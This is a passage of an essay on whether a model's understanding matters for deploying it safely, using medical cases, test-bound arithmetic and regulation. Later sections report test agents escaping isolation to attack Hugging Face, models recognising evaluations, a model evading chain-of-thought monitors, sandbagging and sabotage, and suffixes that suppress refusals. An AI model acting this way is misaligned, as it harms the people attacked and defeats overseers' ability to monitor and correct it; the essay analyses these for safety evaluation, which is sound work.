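Other critics say that models lack some specific ability that intelligence requires. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that learning to predict text does not give a system a model of how the world works, and that without one it cannot plan by predicting the results of its actions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has emphasised reliability for years, thinks that neural networks fail unpredictably when a case differs from those in their training, and that more data will not fix this.

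Results can count against both claims. ARC-AGI-3 partly tests whether a player can build a model of an unfamiliar world and plan with it, and ARC Prize describes Astra as doing so. This is evidence against the view that systems built on language models cannot acquire world models at all. It is weaker evidence about the physical world, where objects are soft, hidden or half-broken and a move cannot be undone. LeCun could also point out that text prediction was only part of Astra's training, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model partly to reinforcement learning, which rewards what works.

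A high average score does not refute Marcus's claim if the remaining failures are impossible to foresee. The trials in imaginary physics support the claim, though they did not include Astra. To refute it, someone would have to show that a model's errors stay rare, or at least predictable, as conditions move away from its training. For a hospital, this is more useful to know than whether the model has a world model.

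Melanie Mitchell, who with David Krakauer wrote the 2022 survey of the debate, doubts that cognitive ability can be separated from physical and social ability. She may be predicting that systems without bodies or social lives will do badly at certain tasks, such as judging whether a frightened patient has understood her instructions. Testers can check that prediction by naming the tasks in advance and measuring how well the systems do them. She may instead be claiming that intelligence by its nature belongs to creatures who live among others and have bodies to look after, in which case no score on a screen-based test would refute her.

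Chen and his colleagues reply to the point about bodies with the example of Stephen Hawking, who, as Johnson recounts it, interacted almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. The example shows that a person can lose nearly all movement and remain brilliant, but not that intelligence can develop without a body, because Hawking had grown up walking, touching things and talking to people, and he could still see and hear.

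Bender (2026), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, objects to this type of argument on other grounds. When an earlier writer compared language models with Deafblind people, she replied that such analogies dehumanise disabled people by likening them to something plainly not human. She counts the Nature commentary as another example. Because she objects to the harm the comparison does, someone could agree with her and still believe that intelligence does not require a body.

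### Objections to the word itself

Bender's best-known argument about these systems is that they are stochastic parrots, but in *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna attack the vocabulary used to describe them, and regard "AI" as a marketing term. In her lecture, Bender traces the term to a 1955 funding proposal by the computer scientist John McCarthy and says that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She thinks this does practical damage by making chatbots harder to criticise, because they share a name with protein-folding models, which biologists have found useful.

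Bender makes a separate argument about the word "intelligence", drawing on a 2021 paper by Alexis Baria and Keith Cross. They argue that describing computers as brains rests on an old hierarchy that values rational people above emotional ones. People have used that hierarchy to justify subjugating women and other races. Researchers who work on definitions of intelligence don't dispute this history. Legg and Hutter open their paper by noting how bitter the arguments over human intelligence tests have been, because they bear on how we value people.

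No benchmark could refute either argument, because neither is a claim about what models can do. Even if Astra finished every game ever made, companies would still use "AI" to sell very different products. OpenAI announced the model as "A new generation of intelligence", which fits Bender and Hanna's description of the word. But their arguments don't show that the systems lack intelligence either, because a term coined to win a grant can come to name something real, and a word with an ugly history can have a measurable meaning. The arguments do give writers a reason to say "learns new games in few moves" when that is what they mean.

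The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes AI as agency without intelligence. On his view, engineers have learned to build systems that pursue goals successfully without any intelligence, much as a dishwasher cleans plates without doing what a person at the sink does. He expects such systems to succeed at more and more tasks, so better results would not count against his view. However, his "agency" is very close to what Legg and Hutter call intelligence, the ability to achieve goals across many environments. He and they could agree on every measurement of a model's behavior and still disagree about whether to call it intelligent.

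Lin grants that models are competent at tasks but warns against treating them as agents with beliefs and desires. Floridi, by contrast, calls these systems agents but not intelligent, though the two may disagree about little except what "agency" means. Lin recommends describing what a system can reliably do, and under what conditions. A doctor choosing between two diagnostic models could use such a description, whereas being told that both are intelligent would not help her choose.

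## Can a decision to deploy ignore whether the model understands?

On the set-aside view, a hospital should choose a language model the way it chooses an infusion pump or a blood analyser, by asking how often it fails, what happens to the patient when it does, and whether a nurse will notice in time. The hospital would need the kind of description that Lin recommends, but it would not need to settle the rest of the debate about understanding.

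The strongest version of the argument for ignoring understanding starts from the premise that a system can harm people only through what it does in some setting, for example by suggesting a dose that a nurse then gives. People can measure what it does there and limit the damage with restrictions, checks and monitoring. If understanding makes a system safer, it does so by changing what the system does, so the measurements already include its effect. On this view, people can judge the risk of deploying the system without deciding whether it understands.

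Queloz and Beckmann call people who think this way "indifferentists". In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, they say that people practise the position more often than they defend it in print. They reject it themselves because they think a doctor with an unusual case cannot avoid asking about understanding. The argument's claim about measurement is the easiest to doubt. It is hard to see how a system could harm anyone except through what it does, but people may not be able to measure that well enough.

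### Replacing the question

Alan Turing made the best-known attempt to replace a question about minds with one about behaviour. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he called the question "can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion and proposed a game instead. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected someone to object that a machine might do something worth calling thinking that was very different from what people do. He replied that we needn't worry about this if the machine plays the game well. He also accepted that consciousness is mysterious, but didn't think anyone had to solve that mystery before asking whether a machine could play the game.

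A hospital could judge a model by its behavior, as Turing proposed, but it would need a different test. His imitation game rewards resemblance to a person, and he expected a good player to get some sums wrong on purpose, since perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine. Deliberate errors would be unacceptable in a dosage calculator.

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra was blunter about the original question. In *The threats to computing science*, a talk he gave in Austin in November 1984, he said that whether machines can think is "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". Somebody about to board a submarine wants to know how deep it can go and whether the hull will hold. Whether its movement counts as swimming depends only on what the English word means. Dijkstra aimed the remark at Turing, which was a little unfair, because Turing had also wanted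 to set the question aside.

Dijkstra cared a great deal about what went on inside programs, although people often quote his line in support of the set-aside view. In the same talk, he described the central challenge of his field as not getting lost in complexities of our own making, and he complained of programmers who get their excitement from not quite understanding what they are doing. He had also been reading about the Space Shuttle's onboard software, and he told the audience he would not ride in the Shuttle. A network with billions of weights that nobody can fully trace is close to the opposite of what he recommended.

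Dijkstra dismissed the question of whether a machine understands, but he insisted that people should understand how it works. Other writers have questioned that requirement. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argued that "interpretable" has no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people who ask for interpretability usually want it as a means to something else, such as fair decisions, which they can often get in other ways. For example, an auditor who suspects that a model takes women's symptoms less seriously than men's can compare its errors for the two groups without looking inside it.

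### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors can reasonably use what works without knowing how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, and it is still uncertain why it helps. London traces the idea to Aristotle, who observed that people with long experience and no theory often get better results than people who know only the theory.

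Good explanations have also misled doctors. For years surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because those people were developing more cancer and dying at a higher rate than those who took neither. About half of the drugs that reach the last stage of trials before approval fail there, although their developers had reasons to expect them to work.

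London concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation where causes are only partly understood, as is often the case in medicine. If a hospital picks a less accurate model because its workings are easier to follow, some patients will go undiagnosed. He calls a blanket preference for simple models "a lethal prejudice", unless someone can show that patients gain enough in return.

He is writing about whether people can explain a model, not whether the model understands anything, but his argument applies to understanding too. Patients take lithium even though the drug understands nothing about mood.

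London sets demanding requirements for deployment. He wants regulators to approve a model for named tasks, as they approve a drug for named conditions, and to discourage other uses. Developers should test it on data from varied settings and look for circumstances in which it fails. Before doctors rely on it, trials should compare it with ordinary care on outcomes that matter to patients, and someone should keep auditing it afterwards. Few general-purpose chatbots could meet these requirements, because their users choose the tasks. Unlike aspirin, a chatbot can also change from month to month, and rewording a request can change its answer. The drug analogy therefore suits a model that reads eye scans better than one that answers whatever a patient types.

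Philosophers call the general approach reliabilism, after the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A model's workings can still matter under this approach. According to *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), a paper on machine learning in healthcare, opacity is a problem to the extent that it gets in the way of making sure a model works beyond the data it learned from or helping clinicians and machines make good decisions together.

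### A condition that is easy to miss

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher then at Google DeepMind, bluntly set aside the question of whether models understand on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk in January 2025 (transcript in Metacast's *Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind)*, 2025). He said that whether a model reasons depends entirely on what one means by reasoning, and that sceptics and enthusiasts each pick the definition that gives them their answer. He would rather check whether the model did what he wanted. If it does the right thing "in all of the cases", he doesn't much care whether it "reasoned its way there or it used a lookup table".

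People who repeat this tend to leave out the words about all the cases, and Carlini's own chess experiments show why those words matter. In 2023 he found that GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an OpenAI language model, could play chess well given only a list of the moves so far. Its moves were nearly always legal, which he took as a sign that it was tracking the board internally. When he switched to the notation of old chess books, which names the squares differently, the model produced text that looked like moves but had nothing to do with the position, whereas a person who knew the board would have managed the old notation, though slowly.

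He also had the model play from an ordinary position that had been reached through a series of absurd moves. Its moves were usually still legal, but they were bizarre, because it had learned to continue games in the style in which they began. Someone who had tested it only on normal games would have measured its strength correctly but been wrong about how it would play from that position.

Carlini thinks it is fair to expect models to fail this way. Researchers used to laugh at anyone who trained a network on one collection of images and complained that it did badly on another, and he thinks the same standard should apply to language models. This is sensible advice about training. For someone deciding whether to deploy a model, it means that a test result holds only for the kinds of cases that were tested.

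Carlini's best guess is that models will stay vulnerable to fairly simple attacks for a very long time. If so, engineers will have to design everything around the model so that even a completely wrong output does not lead to a terrible action. The case for ignoring whether a model understands when deciding to deploy it depends on measured behaviour and safeguards, and Carlini relies mostly on the safeguards.

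### What surrounds the model

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues argued that critics and regulators, as well as sellers, tend to assume that AI products work. They collected many that did not. Some were meant to do impossible tasks, such as identifying criminals by their faces. Others were poorly engineered, failed when real users tried them, or never had the abilities their makers advertised. On this approach, a clinic considering a program to sort referral letters would first check whether it sorts them correctly. If it doesn't, the clinic can reject it without any theory of understanding. This test works best for products with a stated job. It is harder to apply to an assistant sold to "help with anything", because the seller has not said what working would mean.

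The second argument comes from *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write about exaggerated claims for AI. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an e-mail to trick someone into opening a harmful link or file. The e-mail may say only that a deadline is near and that the recipient should open the attached file, as thousands of honest e-mails do. The harm is in the file, which the model that wrote the message is never given. A developer therefore could not reliably stop the model from writing phishing e-mails without stopping it from writing e-mails at all.

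Even a model that fully understood a prompt couldn't detect misuse if the prompt lacked the information needed to identify it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, at the points where attackers use its output. Mail programs already scan messages and block known malicious links, whether a person or a model wrote the message. A company that hosts a model can also review hundreds of requests from one account, which show the user's purpose far better than any single request does.

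A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but objects to their sweeping title. It argues that some precautions work best inside the model and others in the surrounding system, so people have to decide case by case. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor allow for exceptions. For example, they agree that developers should train models to refuse requests for sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anybody does with them.

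They also limit their argument mainly to misuse. They place people's overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice outside the essay's scope, and say that studying the models themselves makes sense for that problem. The essay therefore shows that knowing what a model is like would never be enough, but it doesn't show that a hospital can ignore what the model is like inside.

The same model can be safe in one product and dangerous in another, whether the danger is accidents or misuse. Lin notes that the same base model can sit behind a chat window or control equipment, depending on the software around it. The blog post *AI Safety Is a Category Error* describes an extreme restriction, a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". However capable the model inside is, the worst it can do is give the wrong label. But the system's safety depends as much on what the two answers control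 as on how few there are. If the answers were "open the valve" and "close the valve" on an infusion pump, one wrong answer could kill a patient.

Understanding and safety can therefore come apart in both directions:

| | Safe in its setting | Unsafe in its setting |
|---|---|---|
| **Understands the subject** | A model with a good grasp of hormone disorders suggests Addison's disease, and the doctor measures cortisol and ACTH before treating anyone | A model that grasps what worries a particular employee writes the e-mail that persuades her to open a criminal's attachment |
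| **Doesn't understand it** | A program moves any letter containing "chest pain" to the top of a pile that a nurse reads in full every morning | A chatbot that has picked up only the phrasing of dosage advice answers patients directly |

The table shows that neither property guarantees the other, but they could still be related. Many smokers never get lung cancer, but doctors still ask whether a patient smokes because smoking raises the risk.

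### What a spotless test record proves

Suppose a developer tests a medical model on 3,000 questions, drawn independently and at random from the kind that patients ask, and finds no dangerous answers. If the true rate of dangerous answers is p, the chance of getting through n questions without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians usually report the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one dangerous answer in more than 95% of such tests. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving gives, very nearly,

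p = 3/n

so 3,000 clean answers put the upper bound at about 0.1%. A single dangerous answer among the 3,000 would have raised it to about 0.16%.

Whether 0.1% is good enough depends on how much the model is used. A clinic that asks it 20 questions a day would get, at worst, about one dangerous answer every 50 days. A service that handles 100 million questions a day could produce 100,000 dangerous answers daily and still be consistent with the test result. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but this test can't establish that. To lower the bound to one dangerous answer a day for that service, the developer would need about 300 million clean answers. At a minute each, marking them would take a doctor about 2,500 years of full-time work.

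Safeguards improve the picture considerably. If N is the number of uses and c is the share of dangerous answers that checks catch, the number that get through is

N · p · (1 − c)

Checks that catch 99% of errors reduce the 100,000 to 1,000. Carlini's advice rests on this arithmetic, since adding a check is often easier than making a model ten times more reliable. But c has to be the catch rate for the errors this model makes. Pharmacists who are good at spotting a misplaced decimal point may be worse at spotting a plausible dose for the wrong disease.

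The bound also depends on the questions being independent. If the developer wrote 300 cases and reworded each one ten times, and the model tends to get all ten versions right or all ten wrong, the test amounts to only 300 trials and the bound is 1%.

A bigger problem arises when use doesn't resemble the test. Imagine that all 3,000 questions were about adults, and that 1% of the service's users ask about children. If s is the share of unfamiliar cases, the overall failure rate is

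(1 − s) · p_familiar + s · p_new

The test limits p_familiar to 0.1% and puts no limit on p_new. In the worst case, where the model fails on every question about a child, the overall rate is about 1.1%, or more than a million dangerous answers a day. Nobody expects that to happen, but the reason must come from outside the test, such as other results on questions about children or a view about what the model has learned.

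Random testing is even weaker against an attacker. Carlini gives the example of a program that fails only if a number computed from a file has one exact value out of several billion. Ordinary testing will almost certainly miss this, but an attacker can build a file that triggers the failure every time. Carlini also describes asking models for code that accessed a database. The code worked, so it would have passed a functional test, but it contained a well-known flaw that lets an attacker insert commands.

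Defenders of the set-aside view can answer part of this well by continuing to measure after launch. A developer can release a model to a few users, monitor it, and expand access only if no failures appear. Three million monitored uses without a failure lower the bound on the failure rate to one in a million. Because these are real uses, the worry about unrepresentative questions mostly disappears for users of that kind. The method suits failures that people notice quickly and can put right, but not those so serious that even one would be unacceptable, because monitoring would reveal the problem only after one had happened.

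### What developers and lawmakers ask for

The rules that govern deployment are mostly consistent with the set-aside view. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models by the severe harm they could contribute to, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model is at the "High" level if it could make existing routes to such harm more effective, and at the "Critical" level if it could open up new ones. Each level requires stronger safeguards. Neither definition depends on whether the model understands chemistry or computer security.

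The company applied these levels to hacking in 2026. In February it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. In August it said it could not rule out a Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it confirmed that level in *Path to Astra*. It began releasing the model two days later, with the public version set to refuse advanced hacking requests. The company based these decisions on behaviour. In some cases nobody had yet been able to rule out the behaviour in question, so the company had to act on an upper bound, as with the 3,000 clean answers.

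Anthropic reasons similarly. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements are about what people could do with the model's help.

The EU AI Act also does not rely on the concept of understanding. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The word "infers" need not imply thinking, since statisticians also use it for fitting a line to data. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Many of its duties depend on how a system is used, so it sets strict requirements for ranking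 job applicants that would not apply if the same model suggested recipes. An amendment has postponed those requirements to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

One part of the Act applies to models regardless of how they are used. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such thresholds arbitrary, for the same reason that they doubt safety can be a property of a model. The Act's threshold depends only on computation, not on whether the model understands anything. The Act does require understanding from people, since those who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand what it can do and where its limits are.

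Some academic publishers have built one side of the debate over whether language models understand into their rules about manuscripts. Lin examined publishers' policies as they stood in April 2026 and found that SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science both described language models as "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin suggests asking instead which kind of creative or critical task is at issue, and how reliably the system performs it under documented conditions. An editor could apply that test without deciding whether the sceptics are right, and wouldn't have to rewrite it if the sceptics turned out to be wrong.

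### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

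People who think these agents understood what they were doing and people who think the agents were only producing likely text can agree on all of those facts. They would also have agreed that the urgent response was to stop the agents and close the gaps in their confinement. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks. None of these steps required an account of understanding, and it would have been reckless to delay them for one.

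The incident shows that testing a system can be risky, not just releasing it. The agents attacked a real company during an evaluation meant to measure what they could do. Testing a system that can act on other computers is already a deployment, so the safeguards have to work before there are any measurements to base them on.

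## When does a safety decision depend on how the model reaches its answers?

OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face without knowing what, if anything, they understood. A doctor deciding whether to act on a model's answer for one patient has a harder decision. If she rejected every doubtful answer, the model would be useless to her, so she needs a way to tell which answers to act on. Queloz and Beckmann argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (manuscript, September 2026) that she can't do this without asking how the model reached its answer.

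### From a test score to a question about the process

A model can score 95% on a benchmark of diagnostic cases by relying heavily on shortcuts, so the score alone may not be a good reason to trust it. Suppose two models each get 950 of 1,000 cases right. One makes its 50 mistakes at random, while the other misdiagnoses exactly the 50 patients whose illness resembles a more common one. If a doctor's patient has such an illness, the first model has a 95% chance of being right and the second has almost none, but the doctor can't tell from the score which model she has.

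She also cannot rely on the model's record with similar patients, because she would have to know the cause of the illness to tell which patients are similar. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that only something that persists from case to case can justify trust in a new one. She therefore has to ask about the process inside the model that produces its answers.

Each useful version of that question matches one of the philosophical accounts of understanding. For example, asking whether the diagnosis fits with what the model says about treatment and complications is close to treating understanding as seeing connections.

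Queloz and Beckmann's reintroduction argument is that someone who refuses to say "understanding" and speaks only of pattern matching still has to separate the patterns that follow the structure of the disease from those that follow the wording of the notes. Once she bases her trust on that distinction, they say, she has reintroduced the concept of understanding under another name. They think a judge faces the same problem with an AI-generated sentencing recommendation, which may reflect how precedents bear on the case or only the case's surface features.

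### Does she need the concept?

Queloz and Beckmann's argument doesn't depend on the word "understanding", because it concerns what the doctor has to find out. One could object that she needs only reliable generalisation, meaning that the model will be right about patients like hers. But someone would still have to specify which cases that covers, which again requires deciding which patients are alike.

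But the objection does show that their conclusion is narrow. The conclusion doesn't imply that the model's words refer to anything, or that Searle was wrong about the Chinese room. Someone who thinks everything a model writes is meaningless could accept each step of the argument and still want to know whether the diagnosis depended on the hormones.

Another objection is that a model with a good record should be trusted just as, London argued, doctors rightly trust treatments that have done well in trials even if nobody knows how they work. Part of the answer is that people usually know more about an instrument than its record, and knowing how it works helps them tell when that record doesn't apply. For example, a laboratory will reject a high potassium reading from a sample whose red blood cells have burst, however well the analyser has performed in the past, because the staff know that burst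 cells leak potassium.

The medical objection is much stronger when a hospital is deciding whether to adopt the model. A trial could give half its doctors access to the model and compare how the two groups' patients do. If the patients of doctors with access did better on average, the hospital would have a good reason to adopt it, however the model reached its answers. But doctors would still need a way to sort good answers from bad ones, because the average result wouldn't show whether a particular answer was right.

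The most practical objection is that the doctor can't inspect the model, because she has neither access to its weights nor time to study them. Even specialists would struggle. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, interpretability methods rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. Queloz and Beckmann reply that evidence about a process comes in degrees, and that the doctor can get some by changing details of the case and seeing how the answer changes. They also note that the system cards developers publish with new models increasingly contain evidence about the model's internal workings. They hope such documents will one day certify that a model uses sound circuitry for particular tasks.

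Such certificates don't exist yet, and a hospital would want somebody other than the developer to check them. The argument is strongest when the case is unusual, a mistake would be serious, and no independent check, such as a blood test, is available.

### Where test results transfer badly

Most decisions to release a model rest partly on tests, so it matters how well test results indicate the way a model will behave in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. In one study it cites, models trained to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Another study, of more than 300,000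 real interactions in a medical setting, found unsafe or ambiguous answers from models with strong benchmark results.

A benchmark makes assumptions about the world, and each false one can widen the gap. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) expresses this as

R_D − R_B ≈ Σ Γ_a, summed over the assumptions a

where R_B is the model's result on the benchmark, R_D its result in deployment, and Γ_a the part of the difference that comes from assumption a. A written case might assume, for instance, that someone has already picked out the relevant symptoms. A patient typing at home may leave out her craving for salt because she doesn't know it matters. The sum is approximate, since the size of each term depends on which assumptions one relaxes first. Its purpose is to rank the assumptions, so that testers can check the most important ones in stages before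 deployment.

A model's caution can depend on how a question is framed. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), models stayed cautious about causal claims in 91.7–100% of cases when questions were framed academically, but that caution declined sharply when users wanted practical advice. These models would have scored well on an exam about the difference between correlation and causation, but an organisation that relied on that score would have been wrong about the advice its customers would get.

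*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives a general form of the problem. Let z = 1 whenever some condition holds that changes the system's behaviour, such as snow for a self-driving car. Tests give little information about the risk in use if

P_test(z = 1) ≤ ε and P_use(z = 1) ≥ δ

where ε is small and δ is large. Suppose the condition occurs in one test case in 10,000. A test of 3,000 cases will then miss it completely about 74% of the time, even if it holds for one user in 20. More cases of the same kind are an expensive way to find it. Some knowledge of the process is cheaper, because it suggests where to look. A team that discovers that its model leans heavily on the patient's age can test it on children before launch.

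### Models that recognise a test

A system can behave differently because it is being tested. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and made the engine run more cleanly during them. The software could do this without understanding air pollution. The test results misled people because the engines ran less cleanly on the road, where the software detected no signs of a test.

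Language models can often detect tests too. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to classify records of the model working on standard evaluations or talking to real ChatGPT users. The copies labelled 98.9–100% of the records from each kind of evaluation as tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. They seemed to rely mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

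A model that can spot a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, and one that notices may not act differently. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute therefore measure prompted and unprompted recognition separately in their *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). Williams and colleagues found unprompted recognition when they tested whether GPT-5.2 would scheme or cheat. In its reasoning, the model explicitly mentioned an evaluation in 1.2% of runs on one group of tests and 26.8% on the other, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Apollo Research and OpenAI had already seen such recognition become much more common during an experimental training run in 2025.

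Testers can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by giving it the same task twice, once in a setting that looks like a test and once in one that looks like ordinary use. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) bases its measure on this comparison. Because the task is the same, a difference in behaviour reflects how the model has classified its situation, whereas under ordinary distribution shift the inputs themselves change. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* adds that some tasks look like tests wherever they occur. If real users set the same tasks, the model will presumably treat those as tests too, so the evaluation will still represent its use reasonably well.

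If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, more tests of the same kind don't help, because they only add more good results. Testers can make their cases harder to distinguish from real use. A developer with access to the weights could also suppress the internal state that represents recognition of a test and check whether the model still behaves well. The set-aside view is weakest here, because people need to know why the model behaved well, and they can't learn that from a record of good behaviour.

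### Written reasoning that omits the cause

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, but the written steps can be sensible and still leave out what produced the answer, as Claude's schoolbook explanation of 36 + 59 did. Suppose a referral letter mentions that an earlier doctor suspected depression. The model writes three paragraphs about weight loss and exhaustion, never mentions the earlier doctor, and answers "depression". If deleting the remark changes the answer to Addison's disease, then the remark was a cause of the original answer that the written reasoning omitted. Chen and colleagues documented omissions of this kind in reasoning models in 2025.

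A model can make such an omission without trying to hide anything. Developers also worry about models that can keep incriminating steps out of their reasoning, because many developers use a second model to read that reasoning and raise an alarm. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes escaped detection on sabotage tasks too.

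These findings come mostly from tests in which the model was instructed to evade monitoring. They show that it can evade monitoring under pressure, which is much weaker than evidence that it does so in ordinary use. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and says that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. Still, if a model can evade a monitor, the absence of an alarm is less reassuring. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

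Future model designs could make this harder. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation before it writes anything. The experts in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would follow its example and take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable enough to monitor.

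### Matching the repair to the fault

To withdraw a model that fails too often, a hospital only needs to know how often it fails. Repairing the model requires a diagnosis, because several faults can produce the same wrong answer. Suppose the model reads the notes of the patient with Addison's disease and answers "depression". Applied to her case, Queloz and Beckmann's distinctions would lead to different repairs:

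| Fault | What testers might see | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| **Missing knowledge** | However they ask, the model can't connect darkened skin with failing adrenal glands | More training on the subject, or a reference text in the prompt |
| **Knowledge not applied** | The model explains the connection when asked but ignores it when reading the notes | Post-training on whole cases, or instructions to account for every symptom |
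| **Knowledge outvoted by a shortcut** | The answer changes to Addison's disease when they delete a mention of low mood | Post-training on cases where low mood has some other cause |
| **Too little computation** | The model gets the answer right when it can write out intermediate steps | A larger allowance for reasoning |

If a developer misunderstands why a model makes an error, a repair can look better than it is. Suppose the model missed Addison's disease because it relied on a shortcut, but the developer thought it lacked knowledge. The developer might add thousands of descriptions of the disease to the training text. The model could then pass every test on Addison's disease but still miss other hormonal illnesses in patients with low mood.

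Safeguards inside the model can fail in the same way. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Queloz and Beckmann cite experiments in which adding a suffix to such a request suppressed a feature that normally triggers a refusal. The model had a mechanism for refusing, and the developer needed to make sure that no wording could stop it from activating. A tester who saw only the dangerous answer might conclude instead that the model had never learned to refuse.

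Testers can't always tell from a model's behavior why it failed. More room to reason may help both a model that failed to apply its knowledge and one that was short of computation, and Queloz and Beckmann accept that testers cannot distinguish these faults from a wrong answer alone. Developers can confirm a diagnosis by changing the suspected mechanism, as researchers did when they restored a model's ability to balance parentheses. A hospital that buys access to somebody else's model can't do that, but it can report the pattern of failures, work around it, or stop using the model for that task.

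### Bender's conditions for use

Bender arrives at a similar concern from the opposite starting point. In a lecture at a Toronto children's hospital, she took it as settled that language models don't understand and asked when people could use their text anyway. Bender (2023), in *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting*, gave these criteria:

- Only the form of the language matters, or somebody can check the content thoroughly and efficiently.
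- The text's fluency would not mislead anyone.
- People can identify and filter out bias and hateful content.
- The task doesn't require originality, so there is little risk of plagiarism.
- The user protects any private data.
- The developer built the model with fair labour practices and without stealing data.

She also wanted clear documentation of the training data, thorough tests for the intended use, and a version that doesn't change without notice. Users should label the text as synthetic, and a person or organisation should be accountable for it. The condition about labour and data concerns whether it is right to use the model, while most of the others concern safety.

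Bender then judged medical uses by whether the user could verify accuracy, could reduce bias and had time to do both. She thought doctors could do both for discharge summaries, but was unsure whether they would have time. For descriptions of test results, she thought they could do both but would not have time. Diagnosis failed the accuracy and bias tests for both doctors and patients, and so did answering patients' medical questions. An interface to a database of vetted information passed both tests. Bender concluded that thorough checking takes so much time and expertise that model output is almost never useful where the stakes are high.

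Bender, Queloz and Beckmann all worry about a doctor who gets an answer from a model and can't easily verify it. Queloz and Beckmann would have her look for evidence about how the model produced the answer, while Bender would have her do without the answer. Bender's position on diagnosis seems too strict, because a diagnosis can be hard to think of but easy to confirm. A doctor who would never have thought of Addison's disease can order the blood tests for it in a minute. Bender's position is more persuasive for patients, who usually can't order tests or judge what the results mean.

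Most of her criteria don't depend on her view of understanding. Someone who thinks that models understand a great deal could still insist on a stable version, tests for the intended use and a person who answers for the result. Better models also still need checking. In *ChatGP-why*, another talk that autumn, Bender (2023) remarked that a search tool based on a language model is arguably more dangerous when it is 95% accurate than when it is 70% accurate. In an invented example, readers catch nine in ten of the errors in the answers they check. If they check every answer from the 70% tool, 3% of its answers mislead them. If they check only one answer in five from the 95% tool, about 4% do. A better tool could therefore mislead readers more often if they checked it less.

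### Checks that need no access to the inside

The doctor can run the simplest checks herself. Queloz and Beckmann suggest changing details that should make no difference. She could reorder the symptoms, alter the patient's name or leave out the earlier doctor's opinion. She should repeat each version a few times, because answers can also vary by chance. If the diagnosis changes with these details, it depended on something irrelevant to the disease. If it stays the same, she has ruled out only the cues she tested.

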